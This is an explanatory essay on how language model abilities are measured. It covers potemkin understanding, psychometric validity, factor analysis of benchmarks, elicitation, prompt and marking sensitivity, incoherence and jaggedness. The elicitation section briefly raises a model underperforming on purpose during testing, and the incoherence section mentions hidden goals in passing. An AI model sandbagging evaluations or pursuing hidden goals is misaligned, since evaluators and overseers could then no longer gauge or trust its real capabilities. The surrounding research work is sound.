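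In one example, Claude correctly identified people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents as second cousins. It then wrote a question in which the grandfather of one person's father was the brother of the grandfather of another person's mother. Claude correctly answered that the two people were third cousins, because the brothers' parents are great-great-grandparents of both. When it later marked this answer, it disagreed with it.

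Across nine models, the doubled rate was 0.62, so about 31% of the marks differed from the expected ones. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the potemkin rate, since a model may also mark wrong answers as correct. But a model's marks can differ from the expected ones for reasons unrelated to the concept, such as failing to produce a wrong answer when told to or marking too strictly.

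Models may mark answers strictly. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz and Peña (2026) gave models definitions from an international standard, some of them falsified. Most of the models detected the false definitions with high accuracy, but they also rejected many correct ones. A model that rejected every answer in the automated procedure would get a potemkin rate of 1, however well it understood the concepts.

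### How strong the evidence is

People can also define concepts they cannot apply. Most economics teachers have probably met a student who can recite the definition of Pareto optimality but cannot find a Pareto-optimal outcome in a table of payoffs. If many people who pass the definition test would also fail the other tasks, a definition is not a keystone, and the experiment shows only that definitions are poor tests for people as well as models.

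Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. The ABAB example is convincing, but the Reddit responses are less so because informed people may disagree about whether someone's remark displays a particular bias. Learning how much of the 27.5% error rate is peculiar to models would require giving the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly.

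The team tested whether a single definition is too weak a keystone, since a teacher who hears a student state the quadratic formula will usually want to see it used a few times. They simulated stricter keystones that required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and counted a concept as understood if the model answered 10 further questions correctly. Adding questions to the keystone improved the results only modestly. But 10 correct answers in a row is a demanding standard, which even a model that is right 90% of the time would meet only about 35% of the time.

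The formal definition is even stricter, since a single wrong answer makes f different from f\*. By that standard, a poet who once miscounted the syllables in a line would not understand haiku. The argument works for people only if we ignore their occasional mistakes, and a fair comparison would have to do the same for models.

Later studies have tested similar gaps on other material instead of repeating the experiment. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. On the SimpleToM benchmark, a Llama model recognised characters' mental states correctly 99.4% of the time, but predicted or judged their behaviour correctly only 27.5% of the time. Every model tested on SimpleToM had a gap of at least 21 percentage points.

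On another benchmark, OpenToM, the gaps ranged from 8.5 points to slightly below zero. On a third, a Qwen model did better on the questions that looked harder than on the basic ones. The gap between stating knowledge and using it therefore still existed in 2026, but it depended heavily on the model and the test. This is a weaker conclusion than the claim by Mancoridis and colleagues that potemkins are ubiquitous.

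Models can also produce things that they cannot answer questions about. Ananya reports on a 2024 study in which Dziri and her colleagues asked GPT-4 and other models about AI-generated text and images, and the models often answered wrongly. Dziri calls this a paradox, because people generally have to understand something before they can write it correctly. An examiner who accepts a well-written essay as proof that a student understands the subject relies on this being true of people, and should not assume it is true of a model.

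There is a similar gap in grammar. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares the grammatical knowledge evident in the probabilities that models assign to text with the knowledge they show when asked directly. For the languages with the most resources, the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 was 47.3 percentage points less accurate when asked directly, while the 27-billion-parameter version was only 7.0 points less accurate. Some of these mismatches may therefore shrink as models grow, though one family's results on grammar are weak evidence about rhyme schemes or game theory.

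### Whether models make the same mistakes as people

Researchers can give models and people the same exam and check whether both get the same questions wrong. They don't have to decide what counts as a keystone to do this.

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* compared the responses of 18 models with those of students on multiple-choice questions in reading, US history and economics. The resemblance was closest in reading, but the correlations were not very strong in any subject. The researchers concluded that exam developers should not use models in place of students to try out new questions. This supports the view that F_l differs from F_h, although a model can find different questions difficult than students do without having any misconception that people lack.

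A more exact method comes from research on fairness in exams. Differential item functioning occurs when two groups of equal overall ability have different chances of getting a particular question right. For example, a reading question about cricket may be harder for equally good readers from countries where few people play it. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* compares people with chatbots, including ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on a school chemistry test and a university entrance exam. Subject experts then examined the questions that showed this difference to learn what made them especially easy or hard for chatbots. If many questions show it, a chatbot and a student with the same total score may have quite different strengths.

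It is also unclear what a model's total score means. Test developers calibrate an exam on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and use the results to decide what each answer indicates about a person. *Position* (2025) points out that a language model does not come from that population. The model still gets a score, but nobody has checked that it means the same thing as a person's score. A human trait may also depend on having a body and a social life, in which case a model may have no equivalent trait to measure.

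The clearest evidence for this concern comes from personality questionnaires. A person who agrees with one statement about enjoying parties will probably agree with the others, and psychologists treat such clusters of answers as evidence of the trait of extraversion. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, gave two established questionnaires to three language models and compared the clusters in the models' answers with those in people's. They found that the questionnaires did not validly measure similar traits in the models, which would make a model's average extraversion score meaningless, and suggest that the models may not have those traits at all.

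The format of the questionnaire may be partly responsible. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes studies in which models wrote freely or chose between detailed courses of action instead of rating abstract statements about themselves. The results were closer to the patterns psychologists expect, such as a strong negative relationship between agreeableness and darker traits. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) drops the assumption that models must have human traits and looks for whatever dimensions emerge when many different models answer human questionnaires. It also notes that changes in prompt wording or further training can shift questionnaire scores substantially. These findings are only indirect evidence about exams, because personality questionnaires, unlike ability tests, have no right answers.

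### Inferring abilities from many scores

If single benchmarks are unreliable, combining many of them might help. Psychologists do this with factor analysis, which explains the correlations between tests by a small number of underlying abilities, called latent because no one observes them directly. With one ability, the model is:

z_ij = λ_j θ_i + ε_ij

Here z_ij is the standardised score of test-taker i on test j, θ_i is the test-taker's ability, λ_j (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on that ability, and ε_ij is everything else, including error. If the ε_ij are independent, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72. If some tests correlate more strongly with one another than this predicts, they probably all depend on another ability as well.

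People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The average correlation between tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024). For language models it is much higher. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) cites Ilić and Gignac's figure of 0.73 for 591 models on 12 tests, and found 0.79 in a set of newer models.

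Scores on different tests are more strongly correlated among models than among people, but this may reflect differences in model size rather than a more unified general intelligence. Larger models do better at almost everything, and Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that researchers who use ordinary factor analysis mistake size for ability. Zhu reports that Kearns found one factor that explained 72% of the variation the tests shared, and that this factor followed the number of parameters. After Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, about the same as for people.

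Computer scientists often use formulas called scaling laws to predict a model's scores from its size, but Kearns objects that these formulas leave out measurement error. In his method, size influences a model's abilities, and those abilities influence its scores, with some error. This method fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis and predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than scaling laws did.

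Companies seldom publish the size of their leading models now, so Zhu used release dates instead. He collected scores on 12 benchmarks for 421 model configurations (many of them the same model at different reasoning settings), and did the main analysis on the 96 configurations with a score on every benchmark. The largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor.

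Four of the benchmarks were meant to represent paid work, and firms may use them when deciding which model to buy. Zhu tested their discriminant validity, meaning whether they measure anything that the academic benchmarks do not. The four benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Several factors together did predict their scores better than one general factor, at least with the prediction methods that worked best. But the improvement was small and extended to the academic benchmarks, so it does not show that the four measure a distinct skill in doing paid work. Zhu concludes that validity studies should test both whether benchmarks form separate factors and whether several factors predict scores better than one, because either test alone could have given a misleading answer.

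Studies disagree about how many abilities there are. Zhu's criteria supported one ability. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues analysed 60 models on 44 benchmarks in *From Benchmarks to Skills* and, by Zhu's account, found eight. An earlier study of 29 models had found three. The studies used different data and different rules for deciding when to stop adding factors, and Zhu considers the choice of rule as important as the data.

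Naming the factors is also a matter of judgement. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fits a latent-ability model to the answers of 5,055 language models to 858 questions from six benchmarks. It identifies factors for quantitative reasoning, procedural common sense and resistance to misconceptions, but the questions most closely tied to each factor came largely from a single benchmark (GSM8K, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, respectively). The factors may be real abilities, but they may also reflect how each benchmark's questions are worded or how much of the benchmark was in the models' training data.

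A more basic limitation of factor analysis as a check on human exams is that it identifies abilities from differences between models, so it cannot detect a weakness they all share. If every model in a sample misread analogue gauges equally badly, their scores on that task would not vary and so could not correlate with their scores on anything else. A firm that needs a model to read gauges would learn more by testing it on a few dozen photographs of the firm's own equipment than from its score on a general scale of ability.

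## Why a wrong answer does not prove ignorance

If a firm tests a model on photographs of its own gauges and gets poor results, the fault may lie in the test rather than in the model's ability to read gauges. The instructions may have been unclear, or the marking program may have accepted only "4.0 bar" and rejected "4 bar". The same model might have done well with a different prompt or a better marking program.

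In July 2020, the writer Gwern Branwen reminded GPT-3 users that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." When GPT-3 failed at a task, he could usually find a prompt and settings that worked. A tester can show that a model is able to do a task by finding one set-up in which it succeeds, but to show that it is unable, the tester would have to rule out every possible set-up, and there are far too many to try.

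A right answer may come from a lucky guess, memory or a shortcut, so success is good evidence of ability only if it continues on new questions that are hard to guess. Repeated failure never proves that a model lacks an ability, but it can make this very likely.

Elicitation is the search for prompts, settings, tools or training that bring out a model's best performance. Nobody can be sure that the search has found the best, so a test result is a lower bound on what the model can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers who test models before release publish their results as lower bounds and disclose how they did the testing, because other people may later find better ways to use the model. A model might also underperform on purpose during a test.

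### When a claim of absence is reasonable

A claim that a model cannot do something becomes more credible as testers try more ways of getting it to succeed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to train the model further on the ability being tested, optimise the prompts, connect useful tools and have several copies of the model work together. The review gave this commitment a score of 75% and called for specifics, such as how much computing power the developer would use for the extra training. Without such details, an outsider can't tell how thorough the developer's attempts are.

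If a model still fails on new examples after extra training on thousands of worked ones, it probably hasn't just misread the request. Success after training is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the ability instead of revealing it. This distinction matters to a hospital that plans to use the model as sold, but hardly at all to a laboratory worried about what an attacker could make the model do.

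Most published studies don't report enough for readers to judge how hard the testers tried to elicit a model's best performance. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined papers that tested language models between 2022 and April 2026. Only 21.2% of the full articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they don't know how many of the conclusions would change with better elicitation. They cite a 2024 finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that on some tasks the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version.

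### Wording and layout

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a prompt's layout affects scores. Across 53 tasks, the study varied features that carry no meaning, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation between a label and its text. The median difference in accuracy between equivalent layouts was 7.5 percentage points. The largest difference, which other researchers often quote, was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B.

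Small differences in layout can change which model looks better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least 2 points in another.

Prompts often include a few solved examples to show the model what kind of answer the tester wants. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different characters as the separator between these examples and changed nothing else. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?".

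The GPT-4o result depends heavily on that question mark. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over all the separators, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so its score with "?" was about four standard deviations below the average. Without that score, the standard deviation would have been under 6 points. Most testers would not have badly underestimated GPT-4o, but one who happened to choose "?" as the separator would have.

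Su and colleagues also tried stating in the prompt which separator was used. This raised Llama-3.1-70B's average score on a test of common sense from 52.2% to 77.8%. The model could evidently answer many questions that it had been getting wrong only because of how the examples were laid out.

### How much of the effect comes from the marking

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that rigid marking causes much of this apparent sensitivity. Many testers mark multiple-choice questions without reading what the model writes. They use a program that compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and counts the most probable one as its choice. Sclar and colleagues got their main results this way. The program can record the wrong choice if the model was about to write "The answer is B", because the model may then assign little probability to any bare letter.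 Other programs search the model's text for exact wording and mark a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it differently.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates each. They marked the answers in the usual rigid way, then had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's scores under rigid marking ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With Gemini as the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The rankings of four open models also became much more consistent across templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, a conventional program that recognised equivalent expressions was about as consistent as Gemini, so the inconsistency came from the rigidity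 of the marking, not from using a program to do it.

This is good evidence that the largest figures, including the 76 points, reflect the marking more than the models. But part of the effect remains. Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of the answers, and the verdict was the same under all 12 templates for only 73% of the questions. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, it was 52%. They take these figures as proof that templates hardly matter, but the models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the 27% of questions where the verdict changed. The average stayed steady because some answers became right while others became wrong. A steady average is enough for comparing models, but a patient who asks one question may get a right or wrong answer depending on the template.

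The templates in that study were also clean, well-written text, whereas real users make typing mistakes. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The most damaging changes to individual words, such as typos and stray spaces, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrasing lowered their scores by 0.4 and 5.7 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its normal settings. Claude's results support Hua and colleagues on paraphrases, but also show that a strong model can lose several points when the text is messy.

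Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. If q is the share of a question's versions that the model answers correctly, then:

total variance = variance of q across questions + average of q(1 − q)

The first term is large when the model consistently gets some questions right and others wrong. The second is large when rewording a question changes whether the model gets it right. The second term accounted for more than 25% of the total for the commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. These shares are upper limits on the effect of wording, because the team ran each version once and could not separate that effect from chance.

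Wording can account for a large share of the variance even if it affects few of the questions. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in every version, and each of the other 10 correctly in half of its versions. The first term is 0.0225 and the second is 0.025, so wording accounts for 53% of the variance.

The same dispute arises in medicine. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) reworded questions from MedMCQA, a medical benchmark, and concluded that models usually cope with synonyms but often fail when the sentence structure changes. One example describes a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough and a barrel chest. The model must return its diagnosis in a data format with fixed labels. Given the original text, it correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. When the vocabulary changed, it gave the same diagnosis but used the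 wrong labels. When the sentences were reordered, it wrongly diagnosed pulmonary oedema.

A rigid marking program would count both changes as failures, though only one shows a medical mistake. But if the hospital's software reads the answer by its labels, the wrong labels are a failure too. So whether rigid marking is unfair depends on how the hospital will use the answers.

Alkaeed's study is weak evidence about current models because it tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and older specialised models such as BioBERT. Some of the rewording may also have changed the meaning. One substitution presented as harmless replaces "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope".

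### Order, examples and room to reason

Reordering a list can change a model's answer. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) asked seven models whether a small set contained a given item. Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered whether the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) contains "East", but got it wrong when Spades and Clubs were swapped. But that model was right 99.5% of the time, and some phrasings of the question produced no mistakes.

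By Branwen's rule, the models' flawless answers to some phrasings show that they have the ability. Hergert and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models' understanding of sets is fragmented. Both claims can be true, because a model that fully understood sets would give the same answer whatever the order of their members. A better prompt can show that a model has some ability, but failures under other prompts are still evidence that its understanding is incomplete.

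The order of answer options also affects a model's score. Alkaeed cites an earlier study in which GPT-4's score fell by about 2.8% when the options were reordered. The labels on the options can have a larger effect when no answer is clearly right. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes an experiment on moral dilemmas in which changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences.

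According to research that Su and colleagues review, solved examples can help a model even if they have little to do with the question, perhaps because they show the expected format. The order of the examples can also change the score, and the best order for one model often isn't the best for another. Order matters much less when a model receives hundreds of examples.

Letting a model reason before it answers can make a much larger difference. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) traces the practice to 2022, when researchers found that models did better at arithmetic after seeing worked solutions. They then found that a simple phrase asking for reasoning could have a similar effect. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o solved 42% of 100 GSM8K arithmetic problems when it had to answer immediately and 90% when it could reason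 first. A tester who saw only the first result would have missed more than half of the problems the model could solve. But reasoning gave no consistent advantage on the other three benchmarks, and typos lowered the 90% score to 70%.

Reasoning therefore raises scores more reliably than it reduces sensitivity to wording. Romanou and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.79 points to word-level changes without reasoning and still lost 2.38 with it. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score a robot's actions against an instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 more consistent when the instruction was reworded, but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less consistent.

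### Tools

A model that makes mistakes when multiplying five-digit numbers in text may get them right if it can run a calculator. The test without the calculator measures how well the model multiplies unaided, but it doesn't show how the model would do in a product that includes one.

The effect of tools is hard to isolate from published results. Gringras and Salahshoor give an illustrative calculation for programming tasks in which a model without tools keeps 69% of its performance. But the comparison behind that figure also replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, so the change of model may explain some of the loss. They also make the more general point that small handicaps compound. If nine features of a test each independently reduce performance to 95% of what it would otherwise be, the model keeps only 63%. In practice one feature may offset another, so the 63% figure is a warning rather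 than an estimate.

### Success in at least one of several attempts

A model that fails once may succeed if asked again. Suppose it answers a question correctly with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p = 0.2 and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A developer could truthfully report that the model can usually solve the problem within ten attempts, while a user who asks once gets a wrong answer four times out of five. (The chance that all ten attempts succeed is about one in ten million.)

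A model may therefore be able to do a task and still fail at it on a given attempt. Branwen compared using a half-working prompt to teaching a cat a trick. The cat did the trick perfectly last time, so it can do it, but this time it won't. "Won't" suggests a choice, but a low probability of success is enough to explain the behaviour.

Repeated attempts are most useful when someone can easily recognise the right answer. A programmer can generate ten versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests. But a doctor who receives ten diagnoses, one of them correct, still has to work out which one. A method called self-consistency takes the most common answer from several attempts. If the model is right 20% of the time, this may work when the wrong answers are all different, but not when the model gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time.

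One success in several attempts does not always show knowledge either. Someone who guesses at random on a four-option question has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. One success is much stronger evidence of knowledge on tasks that are almost impossible to do by guessing, such as writing a working program.

Testers cannot tell from a model's average score on single attempts how much repeated attempts would help. A model might score 20% because it has a one-in-five chance on every question, in which case ten attempts at each would solve about 89% of them. Or it might solve the same fifth of the questions every time and never solve the rest, in which case more attempts would add nothing. To find out, testers have to ask each question many times. Even if the model fails a question 100 times in a row, its success rate on that question could still be as high as about 3%, at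 95% confidence, and this upper limit applies only to the prompt tested.

### What a buyer can learn from the best score

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find prompts that raised a model's scores despite having nothing to do with the task. A language model wrote 24 candidates, with a ban on words related to the subject, and then wrote variations on the five best over several rounds. On seven benchmarks, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 59.8% with a standard request to reason and 73.2% with the prompts found by the search. The prompts also had to make the model answer directly, so some of the gain may have come from answers that were easier to mark. The smallest model did slightly worse with the irrelevant prompts than with the standard request.

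Either score could mislead a company deciding whether to buy the larger model. Its employees will type ordinary requests, so 73.2% is higher than the score they would get. But if the company tests the model only with ordinary requests, it may reject a product that a better prompt would have made good enough.

The company can put a prompt that works well in front of every request, so that employees don't have to find one. It would need to test that prompt inside the finished product, because the reasoning instruction that always solved the car-wash question when used alone often failed inside longer prompts. Employees will still phrase their requests differently. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point difference between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, an older model, which scored 9.4% with the worst.

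*Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) therefore repeated its tests of small models with three neutral rewordings of each prompt. It advises companies to check reliability across wordings when a small model falls just short of the required standard and a better prompt or light training might close the gap, because a score from a single prompt is fragile in those cases. Companies should look at the score for each wording as well as the average, because an employee who always uses the wording that works worst will consistently get results at that lower level.

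## Why the errors are hard to predict

Suppose a model gets 90% of the test questions right with the prompt a company has chosen. The company would still like to know which requests the model will get wrong. These errors are hard to predict partly because sampling draws each token at random, so the model may answer the same request differently on different runs. The model also gets some questions wrong every time, although nothing about them looks hard to a person.

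Repeating a request helps reveal a model's errors only when its answers vary. If a model reads a pressure gauge as 4.0 bar, then 2.5, then 4.0 again, a technician knows not to trust a single reading. But if it gives 2.5 bar ten times, she learns little from the repetition, because a model that read the gauge correctly would be just as consistent. She can only find the error by looking at the gauge herself. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token, doesn't solve the problem either, because the model will usually settle on one of its readings, which may be the wrong one.

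A persistent error may also come from a faulty test question. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field from Stanford University's HAI institute, describes a method that flags questions with unusual patterns of answers for experts to review. At best, 84% of the flagged questions were faulty.

Current models still get the same question right on one run and wrong on another, some much more often than others. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on 161 questions about scientific images, three times each. The models answered similar numbers of questions correctly at least once, but the top scorers were far more consistent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was right all three times on 103 questions (64%), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 101. Three runs are too few to identify a persistent error, though, because a model that is right half the time on a question will fail all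 three runs about one time in eight.

### Separating scatter from persistent error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, used a standard statistical formula to measure how much of a model's error is scatter:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how far individual answers spread around that average. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model repeats the same mistakes every time and 1 if all the error comes from variance.

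Suppose a question has four options, of which A is right. Each answer can be written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and B is (0, 1, 0, 0). The error of an answer is the sum of its squared differences from A, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. One model answers B ten times. Another answers A five times, B twice, C twice and D once, so its average answer is (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1).

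| Ten answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0% |
| A five times, B twice, C twice, D once | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 66% |

Taking the most common of several answers will usually rescue the model that scatters, but not the one that always answers B. (Hägele and colleagues used this squared version and two others. Their main results use one that compares probability distributions, and they report that all three versions gave similar results.)

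Researchers confirmed that combining answers helps on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, by collecting 320 answers to each question from OpenAI's o4-mini. When they averaged the answers in groups, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, but the bias stayed the same. Averaging ten answers therefore removes about 90% of the variance and none of the bias. Averaging is also impractical for a model that takes actions, because a firm can't, for example, send the same payment ten times and average the results.

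The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which attempted most questions 30 or more times. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. Incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Harder questions tend to take longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts were more incoherent than the shorter half but about equally accurate, so length isn't a good warning that a particular answer is wrong. But when the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, a setting that allows longer reasoning, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a model has trouble settling on an answer, rather than the cause of the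 incoherence.

Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when a larger model's answers scatter less. For example, if a larger model cuts bias² from 30 to 5 and variance from 10 to 5, incoherence rises from 25% to 50%. In the Qwen3 results, accuracy improved with size at every level of difficulty, and on the hardest questions bias fell faster than variance.

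Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is a model meant to run a nuclear power plant that gets distracted by French poetry. This conclusion goes well beyond their experiments, which used models from the summer of 2025 on tasks where the intended answer was clear. As they acknowledge, their method can't reveal much about hidden goals. It may also overstate how much answers to the science and general knowledge questions would vary for an ordinary user, because the prompt for each attempt contained a different set of solved examples.

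### Errors on questions that look easy

Persistent errors would do less damage if people could tell which questions a model was likely to get wrong. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested whether models fail where people expect them to. They compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. Some had only learned to predict text, while developers had trained the others further to follow instructions, in many cases using human feedback.

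The questions came from five domains, and the team needed a measure of difficulty for each:

| Domain | Task | What makes it harder for people |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add numbers of 1 to 100 digits | More carrying |
| Anagrams | Unscramble words of 3 to 20 letters | More letters |
| Geography | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | A less well-known starting city |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Ratings by people |
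| Transformations | Reformat or extract information, such as a patient's list of drugs | More text and more changes to it |

They surveyed people about how hard the questions seemed, and used the answers to put all five measures on one scale from 0 to 100. A question's score is the percentage of people the participants would expect to get it wrong. Unscrambling "efe" into "fee" scores about 18, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and unscrambling the letters of "acknowledgements" scores 97. The participants were mostly not experts, so the scale shows how hard questions look to the general public.

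The models answered every question under 15 prompts, at temperature zero. That produced about 4.2 million answers, which a program sorted into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, admissions of ignorance and text that did not answer the question.

Human expectations were useful on average, because models got fewer questions right as difficulty rose. But hardly any model had a level of difficulty below which it was reliable. The one exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues note that someone who has watched a model add 50-digit numbers will reasonably trust it with small ones, and may then find that it fails when told to "Add 3913 and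 92" but succeeds when given "3913 + 92 =".

The models also changed in how they failed. Early models often avoided answering, but later ones did so far less, and GPT-4 almost never did. Plausible wrong answers replaced much of the avoidance. The team measured this with the ratio i/(a + i), the share of failures that were incorrect answers (i) rather than avoidant ones (a). The models didn't avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones, so an answer to a hard question was no sign that the model could handle it.

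This comparison makes the early models look more cautious than they were. Much of their avoidance was text that did not address the question. When the later models avoided a question, they more often said that they did not know. Even so, users can spot a reply that ignores the question more easily than a plausible wrong answer, which they have to check.

A second survey tested how well people do that checking. Participants marked models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they recognized as hard. The rate varied with the domain and the difficulty, and the study reports it as curves instead of a single figure. It was low enough to be safe only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Those are easy to check. For example, anyone can see whether "quoting" uses the letters of "ngiotuq". Checking the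 largest city within 98 km of Altea, in Spain, takes a map and more time. Experts would probably have caught more of the errors in their own subjects, but many people use models for subjects they don't know.

These models are old, and none used tools or reasoned at length before answering. Newer models do much better on easy questions, but even the best made some mistakes on the simple questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. This suggests that the main finding of Zhou and colleagues still holds in a weaker form, since there is no range of easy questions on which the best models never fail.

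### Jaggedness and how to measure it

Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who helped found OpenAI, popularised the phrase "jagged intelligence" in 2024 for this mixture of impressive abilities and elementary failures. A year earlier, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, the business professor Ethan Mollick and colleagues had studied office workers using AI and described a "jagged frontier" between the tasks it could and could not do, a term VentureBeat credits to Mollick. The frontier didn't match how difficult people thought the tasks were. The roboticist Hans Moravec had noticed something similar in 1988, when computers were better at high-level reasoning than at basic perception.

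Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a way to put a number on jaggedness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start from how a model compares with people on each task:

z = (model's score − average human score) / standard deviation of human scores

Capping z at a limit such as 3 in either direction keeps one superhuman result from dominating. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the capped values across all tasks. A model that is two standard deviations better than people at every task has an index of 0, and so does one that is two standard deviations worse at every task.

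The worked example compares two Gemini models with the human average on two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above average on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 1.02 below average on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. With two tasks, the jaggedness index is half the distance between the values, or 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro was 2.29 above average on AIME and 0.47 above on ARC-AGI-1. Its index was lower, at 0.91, because it improved more on the weaker task.

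Morris and colleagues intended this only to illustrate the method, and two tasks are limited evidence about a whole model. The index also does not measure the risk of an unexpected failure. A model with perfect scores on both tests would still have an index of about 0.47, because it would be 2.50 standard deviations above the human average on AIME but 1.57 above it on ARC-AGI-1. A buyer would learn more from the two separate values than from the index.

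Reading a clock is the best-known current example of jaggedness. ClockBench, a test by the technologist Alek Safar, uses 180 clock designs and 720 questions. Stanford HAI reports that the best model in March 2026, GPT-5.4 High, read 50.6% of the clocks correctly, while people read 90.1% correctly. (The report's highlights give the model's score as 50.1%, but its main text and chart give 50.6%.) When people were wrong, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours.

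The AI Index contrasts this result with a gold medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but a different model, Gemini Deep Think, earned that score. A fairer comparison uses two results from the same model. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rating on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, but it read only 8.9% of the clocks correctly.

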